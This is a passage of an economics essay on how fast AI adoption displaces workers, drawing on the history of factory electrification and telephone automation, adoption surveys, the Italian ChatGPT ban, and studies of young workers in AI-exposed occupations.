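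It is hard to say whether the ceiling is realistic. His central value is 2.6% of the workforce a year, or more than four million people in the United States. The federal programme that his retraining times come from trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people who lose their jobs never enter such a programme and instead find work by applying for jobs. For them, capacity is the number of vacancies they could fill, which can grow. In a boom, employers might hire many more people than usual, and some would train them.

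If capacity grew by 5% a year, the welfare break-even would drop only from 7.2% to 6.5%. If capacity grew as fast as people lost their jobs, one worker's job loss would no longer lengthen another's wait. Speed would then matter only through savings, pay and the limits of attrition, which Beraja and Zorzi, Fan, and Korinek and colleagues describe. Each would still make a slower path better for workers, but the benefit would be smaller or harder to separate from the size of the shock.

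## How long firms take to adopt a new technology

Electricity took decades to spread, and people who think later AI releases would do little to slow the transition often cite this. It supports their view only if good electric machines were already available and firms were slow to reorganise around them. If the machines weren't yet worth buying, another year without improvements would probably have delayed their spread by about a year.

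### Electric motors in steam factories

The best-known case comes from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to HNN, a history website that retells David's argument. American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until the 1920s.

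Factory buildings were the main obstacle to electrification. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts running at the same speed, and owners stacked the floors around it. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work organised as before. In the 1920s factories began giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement known as unit drive. They could then remove the shafts, move into single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

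Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the electrification of factories to 1880–1930. He thinks the energy savings mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and equipment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the new kind of factory to markedly faster productivity growth in American manufacturing after the First World War, nearly four decades after the first power stations.

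*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which David blamed the delay on the cost of replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose a new factory costs $1 million and the old one would last another 15 years. Building the new one a year early costs the owner a year's interest, or $50,000 at 5%, so she will wait unless the new layout saves at least that much a year.

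Firms therefore caused most of this delay. Cheaper electricity helped in the 1910s and 1920s, so the technology played some part too. But if small motors had arrived a year or two later, owners would still have had the same old buildings and would have replaced them at much the same time.

### Averages across countries

Cross-country figures look like stronger evidence because they cover so many technologies, but the oldest technologies pull the averages up. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention, on average, and that newer technologies spread faster than old ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, covers 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, in 139 countries and finds an average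 of 41 years. Among the oldest technologies, the mean lag was 130 years for cotton spindles, which date from 1779, and 110 years for ships, which the researchers date to 1788, according to *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post on later related research.

These lags are a poor guide to what a delayed release would do. They are measured from invention, so they include the time inventors took to produce something worth buying. For chatbots, the lag would begin with the 2017 research that made them possible, five years before ChatGPT. The lags also reflect wars, trade barriers and poverty, and nobody can neatly divide a 45-year lag between slow development of the technology and slow adoption by firms.

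Poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the World Intellectual Property Organization's paper estimates that developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced ones. Inside rich countries, access to AI also seems to be spreading much faster than heavy use.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that let callers connect themselves without an operator. AT&T, which came to run most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records to work out why this took so long, and found that the causes changed over time.

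Until about 1917, limits in the technology delayed AT&T's adoption of automatic switches. The company began experimenting with them in 1902, but early trials saved no money, and human operators were fast and accurate. Once the machines could match the operators on speed and errors, AT&T's engineers recommended dial service for large cities, expecting it to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%.

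By then AT&T had built its whole business around the operator. Besides connecting calls, she timed them, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who were lost or in trouble. To replace her, the company needed new telephones, directories, accounts and ways of handling emergencies, as well as regulators to approve new prices and customers who knew how to dial. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, so AT&T had to add letters to the dial. Converting an exchange took two or three years of preparation, and then engineers cut the old wires and connected the new ones in a few minutes.

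Small towns waited longest for dial service because they had less to gain from it. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 1,000 subscribers make about 500,000 pairs and 45,000 make over a billion. This made operators expensive in cities and fairly cheap in towns. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, then spread further as towns grew and the equipment improved. Congress was told at a 1940 hearing that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but that took until 1978.

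Local managers also made a difference. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

This case supports both sides. Better equipment mattered a great deal before 1917, and in small towns for decades afterwards. AT&T wanted to reduce its rising operator costs, so a year's delay in producing a reliable switch might well have delayed dial service in the large cities by nearly a year. After 1917, the speed of adoption in those cities depended on AT&T's own preparation. AT&T also had no serious competitor in most cities, which may have let it take its time. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains much, because AT&T had plenty of money, made its own equipment, and operated under regulation that rewarded capital investment.

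### What happened to the operators

The switch from telephone operators to dial service was slow nationally but sudden in each city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that after a city switched to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Those jobs had made up about 2% of employment for young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired most of its operators.

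Attrition might have absorbed much of this job loss. Internal AT&T memos put operator turnover at up to 40% a year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators that stopped hiring would have about 22 left after three years, close to the number it needed after the switch. But the exchange needed a full switchboard until the last day, so it had to keep filling jobs that were about to disappear. A refund model that takes over a few kinds of dispute at a time would let a firm make more of its cuts through attrition.

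Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to follow individual women from one census to the next, since most changed their names when they married. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be working as operators, a drop of roughly a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. The women who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. A government survey at the time covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, often at lower pay and after a period without a job.

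Girls who grew up after the switch did much better. They were as likely to work as earlier cohorts, mostly because they became secretaries, typists or food servers instead. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell much. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand, which fits the evidence that losing a job does more harm in a slump.

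The history of telephone operators is therefore encouraging for newcomers but discouraging for people already in the job, even when a technology takes sixty years to spread. Today's newcomers may fare worse than the operators' history suggests, because automatic switching replaced a single occupation while offices were hiring many women, and AI is now best at office work.

### Complementary investment and the J-curve

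AT&T's redesign of its numbers, bills and directories was complementary investment. Such investment distorts productivity figures in a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. While a firm reorganises, its staff spend time on work that the figures do not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the firm benefits from that work, and measured productivity rises by more than the technology alone would justify.

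Suppose the support firm's 200 agents each settle 50 cases a day. In the first year of a move to AI, 20 of them clean up customer records, rewrite procedures and train colleagues. In the second year, 10 of them are still doing this.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff preparing for AI | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Staff settling cases | 200 | 180 | 190 | 200 |
| Cases a day for each person settling them | 50 | 50 | 54 | 65 |
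| Cases a day for the whole firm | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,260 | 13,000 |
| Measured productivity (cases per employee) | 50 | 45 | 51.3 | 65 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although nobody is working less. By the third year it is 30% above its starting level, not counting the 30 person-years spent on preparation. Averaged over all three years, the firm settles only about 7.5% more cases than before.

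With the same numbers, the firm needs nearly all its agents for the first two years, so someone looking at its payroll then would conclude that AI had no effect on jobs. In the third year, if customers still bring 10,000 cases a day, it needs only 154 agents.

McElheran et al. (2025) studied American manufacturing plants that used AI in production, with Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Adoption reduced productivity at first, especially in older businesses, but plants that had adopted earlier and survived grew faster later on. The plants also shed workers early, so job losses can come before the productivity gains, unlike in the support firm's table. Industrial AI of that period often came with robots and sensors on a production line. Preparing an office for a language model is probably cheaper, and the initial drop in productivity may be smaller.

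Some technologies need hardly any of this preparation. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant much as they had planted other corn, and antibiotics, which doctors could prescribe without changing how they practised. Both spread quickly. A technology needs more preparation when more tasks depend on the one it takes over. Suggesting a reply to a customer affects few other tasks, but deciding a refund also involves payments, stock records, fraud checks and the shop's legal obligations.

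### How much firms and workers use AI

The best measure of AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% did by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The figure then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in any business function.

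Since then, use has risen steadily, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data. The question then changed again. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people used to call it AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. Use is much higher at large firms. Willison's averages to early October are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

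Firms also seem to predict their own AI use well. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

In the survey's 2026 supplement, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026) found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About 66% of firms used it to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. In 23% of firms, employees used AI themselves, sometimes where the firm had not adopted it, as when an agent at the support firm pastes a complaint into a chatbot.

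Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that had put AI into their business functions and spent money on changing their operations. After accounting for those factors, they found no such link with employees' own use of AI. These are correlations, and struggling firms may both cut staff and try AI, but they suggest that redesigning a firm's processes around AI puts jobs at greater risk than employees using chatbots themselves.

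Most workers still make little use of AI. In a national survey from November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. Poleg reports that nearly four in ten had used it in the past week by the second quarter of 2026. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 24% of people who use AI at work had done so daily in the previous week, while 30% had not used it at all.

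Bick, Blandin and colleagues run the survey that Allen draws on. Their paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), describes American use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the findings, the share of job tasks for which at least half of workers use it is below 3%. FRED's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which comes from the same survey, puts the working time saved at 2.2% in early 2026, or about 50 minutes of a 40-hour week, up from 1.6% a year earlier. This is an average over all workers and relies on their own estimates.

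Firms in other rich countries report a similar pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to cut their own workforces by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas American employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

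AI use is hardest to measure when firms have built it into their work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "scaling", and people who answer a McKinsey survey on AI are probably keener on it than most.

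| Kind of use | Who | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in the business | US firms | October 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| Any use at work | US workers | November 2025 | 40.7% | Allen |
| Daily use at work | US workers | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Scaling AI agents | Respondents at large organisations | Mid-2026 | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Scaling AI agents | Respondents at smaller organisations | Mid-2026 | 22% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
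| Working hours saved | US workers | Early 2026 | 2.2% | FRED |

### Why the headline rates differ

Estimates of AI adoption vary enough to support claims that it is widespread or that it is rare. For late 2025, Allen lists rates of 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%, all from respectable American surveys.

Some of the gap depends on whether a survey counts firms or workers. In a hypothetical economy, 95 firms have five people each and five firms have 300 each. Fifteen of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, and half the people in those 19 firms use it personally. Then 19% of firms use AI, 65% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 32% of workers use it themselves. Employment is even more concentrated in large firms in real economies. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

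Allen thinks differences in how surveys weight firms are probably the main reason they disagree, but the Census supplement gives some reason to doubt this. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, their estimate of AI use rose from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, which weights firms the same way and covers almost the same period, gave 78%. Weighting explains about 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and how they interpret the question. Census respondents may take "use" to mean something substantial, while an executive under pressure to look modern may count a chatbot licence.

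Payment data avoid that problem but have others. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that the underlying figure, 55.9%, covers firms in the transaction records of Ramp, a company that provides business cards and payment software. Ramp's customers may well be younger and more interested in software than the average firm, and the figure counts a $20 subscription the same as a rebuilt call centre.

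The share of firms using AI at all is the least informative of these figures about job losses, and it will become even less informative as nearly every firm reports some use. Daily use, hours saved and the number of functions that depend on AI are better guides. All three suggest that firms have started adopting AI widely but have not yet reorganised much around it.

### How much of the old delay carries over

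The cases differ in where the delay came from, and AI shares some of their causes and lacks others.

| Technology | How long it took | Delay due to the technology | Delay due to firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | About 40 years from the first power stations to half of factory power | Minor: electricity became cheaper | Major: owners kept usable steam-era buildings |
| Automatic telephone switching | 30 years from invention to AT&T's first dial telephones, then almost 60 to finish | Major before 1917, and later in small towns | Major: years of redesign, then two or three years for each exchange |
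| 15 technologies across 166 countries | 45 years on average from invention | Cannot be separated | Cannot be separated |
| Generative AI in US firms | Four years from ChatGPT to a quarter of firms reporting some AI use | Errors, and weak results on open-ended work | Records, procedures and staff habits |

Comparing adoption rates overstates how fast AI has spread relative to dial telephones. A quarter of firms adopted AI in four years, while AT&T took eleven years to put a third of its telephones on dial. But a telephone on dial no longer needed an operator for local calls, whereas a firm counts as an AI user if an employee used it to draft an advert last week. The saving of 2.2% of working hours may be a fairer comparison, and by that measure AI is still in the early stages of adoption.

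The cause that David emphasised barely applies to AI. The support firm doesn't have to knock down a building, and it pays its agents by the month, so it has no expensive old plant that would give it a reason to wait. Nobody has to manufacture and install equipment in each town either. Unless a firm needs its own computers, these causes of delay have mostly gone, and decades is a poor forecast of how long it will take to adopt a model it can rent immediately.

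Tasks are also linked in firms adopting AI, as they were at AT&T. An old firm with refund rules spread across several systems faces much the same kind of work as an AT&T exchange, so the two or three years one exchange needed is probably a better guide than the sixty the whole network took. Even that may be too long, since AI can now do some of the preparation, such as cleaning records and writing software to connect old systems. For tasks that little else depends on, such as drafting replies, adoption seems more likely to take months.

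Older machines did not improve after purchase the way AI does. A dial exchange built in 1925 did much the same job in 1935, but a support firm that has connected a model to its refund system can switch to a better model within days. For such a firm, pass-through could be high even if connecting the first model took years.

Frequent model improvements can also make firms delay adoption. Suppose preparing for today's model would cost the support firm $300,000 and save it $20,000 a month, but the firm expects a better model in six months that would make half the preparation useless. Waiting avoids wasting $150,000 and gives up only $120,000 in savings, so the firm waits. If the better model were a year away, waiting would give up $240,000, and the firm would start now. Spacing releases further apart could therefore speed up adoption among cautious firms, the opposite of what supporters of pacing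 want. However, much of the preparation, such as merging databases, would stay useful whichever model came next.

Delivering AI models online also removes a delay that protected workers in the past. AT&T's telephone operators lost their jobs one city at a time over decades, partly because the company had to equip and prepare each exchange separately. Fifty customer support firms can rent the same refund-handling model on the same morning, so only differences in how ready they are to use it will spread out the job losses.

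## Do adoption and employment follow release dates?

Nobody has measured the pass-through from release dates to jobs. Measuring it properly would require similar employers to get the same model at different times, for reasons unrelated to the employers. That rarely happens, because developers usually release a new model to most of the world on the same day. Each available study covers only some of the steps between a release and a lost job.

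Even when firms adopt a model long after its release, delaying the release could delay adoption by the same amount, by less, or not at all. Suppose two support firms both adopt a refund model in March 2028, 14 months after its release. One needed those 14 months to test the model on its own refunds and train its managers. The other was merging its databases and couldn't have adopted any model sooner. The table shows when each firm would have adopted the model if the developer had released it six months later.

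| | Release in January 2027 | Release in July 2027 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that needs 14 months with the model | March 2028 | September 2028 | 1 |
| Firm that is merging its databases until March 2028 | March 2028 | March 2028 | 0 |

In the first column the firms look identical, and most research on AI and jobs has only the first column.

### How fast people take up a new model

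Customers who already rent models switch to new ones within weeks. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied the effects of three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where more than a million people and many apps rent models from different developers. He collected daily figures for 249 models between January and April 2025.

| Model | Release | Use of the new model | Use of comparable models |
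|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February | Quickly overtook all of them | No visible fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Rose quickly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, others didn't |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Rose quickly, but stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No visible fall |

After each release, use jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, so a delay would have left customers doing much the same things with a slightly worse model. The two Gemini releases seem to have increased total use, and delaying them might have prevented some of the increase.

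Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the most capable models of its day, but it attracted users with its speed and low price. Over those three months, OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day to more than 250 billion, while spending grew from about $85,000 a day to just over $200,000. Spending per million tokens therefore fell from roughly $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin values all the traffic at April 2025 prices, so the fall probably reflects a shift towards cheaper models. For these customers, cheap releases may have increased use more than powerful ones did.

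Fradkin's evidence is a set of before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Some of the new Gemini customers may previously have rented models directly from developers, in which case their move to OpenRouter would not be growth overall. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many of them write code or run chat characters, and the popular apps among them use several models at once, so changing models takes them very little work. The results show how quickly a release reaches customers who have already connected AI to their software, but not how soon anyone else starts using it.

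No such response to releases is visible among ordinary firms. The share using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose fairly steadily from late 2025 to October 2026. But flagship models came out so often in that period that the effect of any one would be hard to see, and the share doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI.

A jump in AI use caused by a release would most likely appear in software, where agents became able to finish whole programming tasks in late 2025 and 2026. Across all occupations, the share of working time that AI saves rose by only 0.6 percentage points in the year to early 2026, but this average could hide a much bigger change among programmers. Even if it does, demand for programmers held up. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that online job postings for software developers had been growing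 faster than postings for other occupations over the previous year. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though a little more slowly than before.

Even programmers use far less AI than they could. A March 2026 Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with the tasks that people were using Claude to do at work. In computing and mathematics, models could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude was covering 33%. Customer service representatives ranked second in exposure, after computer programmers, partly because businesses were increasingly building Claude into software that handles the representatives' main tasks.

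A Danish survey comes closer to separating the effect of the release from the effect of the employer. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. The workers all had access to much the same public chatbots.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work | Workers who used one daily |
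|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 40% | About 7% |
| Encouraged use, bought a chatbot and offered training | 93% | 28% |

Daily chatbot use differed fourfold between workplaces with access to the same releases. Employers with enthusiastic staff are probably more likely to encourage chatbots, so encouragement doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a few months' delay in releases seems unlikely to change daily use that much.

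### When Italy withdrew ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block about four weeks later. Because the ban was sudden, unrelated to jobs and limited to Italy, it is the nearest thing to an experiment in withholding a model. Two groups of researchers used it to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and reached different conclusions.

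Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although routine work such as debugging fell slightly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any output on the first two working days of the ban, but the effect then shrank.

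Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed, by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more. In this study, beginners' output benefited most from access.

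Beginners did more without ChatGPT in the short study and less in the long one. They may have spent the first few days working instead of dealing with wrong answers, then missed the help as harder problems came up. Kreitmeir and Raschky also recorded only whether a user was active on a given day, which is a coarse measure of output. The longer window is more useful for a question about jobs, though it leaves more time for something unrelated to change in Italy.

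If the longer study is right, individuals' work responds to changes in access within weeks. Losing all AI help would probably have a larger effect, because GitHub's own coding assistant stayed available and Italians could bypass the block with a virtual private network. Kreitmeir and Raschky found some evidence that they did, although Bonabi and colleagues think such workarounds made little difference to their own results.

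None of this is evidence about employment. A team of 100 programmers whose output falls by 6.4% would need about seven more people to make up for it, but no company would hire them for a four-week ban. People would also probably miss an unreleased model less than a banned one, because they have never used it or come to rely on it.

### Freelancers

Clients who hire freelancers have little to reorganise. They can ask a chatbot to write a product description instead of posting the job. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used data from a large online platform to study freelancers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Those in the occupations it affected most, such as writing, won about 2% fewer contracts a month than other freelancers and earned about 5% less. The study found similar losses after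 the release of image generators.

This is the clearest case of paid work declining soon after a release, since the losses came within months of one launch and similar losses followed another product's launch in a different trade. But the losses were small, and the data cover a single platform in the first months after each launch. Freelancers who lost contracts there may have found others elsewhere. The models have improved enormously since, but in early 2026 AI systems still failed at almost all the larger freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so short, simple jobs have probably remained more vulnerable.

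Legal work shows a similar divide between individuals and organisations. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil cases has risen sharply since ChatGPT's launch. Companies have been slower to change, and there is little sign that they are moving legal work from outside firms to their own lawyers. Demand also did not fall faster after 2022 in the specialties where AI does best on tests of legal work.

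### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence about regular employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then tracks employment in each group.

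Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

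The 16% figure that Tawil quoted came from an earlier version of this study, which used a different method. Under the new method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next 11 months.

That allows a rough test of whether jobs follow releases. The shortfall grew by nearly half a point a month in the 32 months after ChatGPT's launch and has grown by a little over a third of a point a month since then, even though OpenAI and Anthropic released flagship models almost four times as often in 2026 as in 2023. This pattern is hard to explain if employers react promptly to each new model. A delayed response is still possible, because many of the recent releases were minor and total employment in an occupation changes slowly even when hiring stops.

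The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, voluntarily or otherwise, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs would have made them more likely to leave. Anthropic's study, which uses a national household survey, also points to hiring. The share of young workers who start a job in a low-exposure occupation each month has been stable at about 2%, while the share who start one in the most exposed occupations has dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the share for the most exposed occupations is 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

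Some people whom employers didn't hire now earn less elsewhere. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors are 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their earnings are 13% lower, partly because more of them start in lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any effect on base pay, but they compare pay across jobs with different AI exposure, so their comparison wouldn't capture the lower pay of a graduate who hoped to write software and ended up working in a shop.

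### The dispute over timing

If AI caused the fall in hiring, the fall should have started after the models were released. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI starting to decline after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. That was several months before ChatGPT came out, so its release can't explain why the decline began. Remote work may also have reduced hiring, because it makes beginners harder to train.

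Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by June 2026.

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
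| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, the same three economists argue that rates do not explain well why beginners in particular suffered. Rates also stopped rising and later fell while the gap continued to widen. But their measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and depends heavily on industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

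Education is a more serious alternative explanation, since controlling for it halves the gap. Whether to control for it is debatable, because chatbots are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so having a degree may be part of the reason AI affects someone's job. If so, the higher estimate is closer to the truth, but the lower one is closer if graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic.

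The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed jobs boomed in 2020, gaining about 13 points on other jobs, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only undid the boom, leaving exposed jobs roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019 relative to other jobs by November 2022. The other 17 points came after that, so a temporary boom can't account for them.

According to SIEPR, once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other causes, the fall in employment among beginners wasn't notable until 2024. Anthropic's hiring figures also diverge in 2024. AI is a much more plausible cause of a change that starts then than of an earlier one, since models were more capable by 2024 and more firms used them. The effect on hiring would then have come between nine months and almost two years after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. As with the two support firms, this is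 an adoption lag, and we can't tell from it what would have happened if OpenAI had waited until September.

It is also unclear how general the decline is. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among young workers was about 13% in the ADP data but about 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. Both figures may be right, because ADP's sample leans towards larger firms, which use more AI.

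### Studies that find little or nothing

The strongest evidence against an early effect on jobs comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024 and compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't. On average, chatbots changed earnings and hours by no more than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations were also losing ground in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere.

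Chatbot use inside a firm probably wasn't what reduced its hiring of young Danes, at least by the end of 2024. But comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss any harm that reaches both. A support firm without AI might lose contracts to one that has it, or freeze hiring because its managers expect to automate soon. Either would reduce hiring among the non-adopters and make adoption look less harmful. The records also end before coding agents arrived.

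American firms that adopt AI don't seem to shrink either. One study that SIEPR cites found that employment at firms buying business AI grew 10% in the two years after they adopted it, though growing firms may be more willing to buy it.

Unemployment shows the same pattern. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear difference, and they estimate that their method would have detected one of about a percentage point. But these groups leave out graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier.

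Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* presents results from the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracked the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch to look for broader disruption. The mix changed slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but this faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved. The researchers say their method could miss small effects but would clearly detect severe disruption. The data end in 2025.

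One study does find worse employment outcomes in occupations where AI has improved most. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, asked AI models to estimate the share of each occupation's work that AI could do at five stages of its development, from before ChatGPT to today's agents. For customer service representatives, the share rises from about 50% with the first chatbots to more than 80% with reasoning models. They then compared American survey data from the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Occupations with larger increases in this share had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

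Of all these studies, theirs comes closest to testing whether jobs follow capability. But it has only one change per occupation over two years, so it can't separate the effects of one release from another's, or the effects of AI from those of anything else that affected the same occupations over that time. The survey also wasn't designed to represent individual occupations. Their finding on unemployment conflicts with SIEPR's and Anthropic's, possibly because they use the increase in exposure and the others use its level.

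The latest national jobs figures are weak, but they don't point clearly to AI. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The largest losses listed in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) were in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transport and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000). Of these, only government employs many people at desks. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI.

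Unemployment fell to 4.0% in the same month, mostly because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. In Levy Yeyati's model, displaced workers who stop looking for work would lower both figures in this way. But retirement or lower immigration would do the same, and the headline figures don't separate occupations exposed to AI from the rest.

### Cutting jobs before the model arrives

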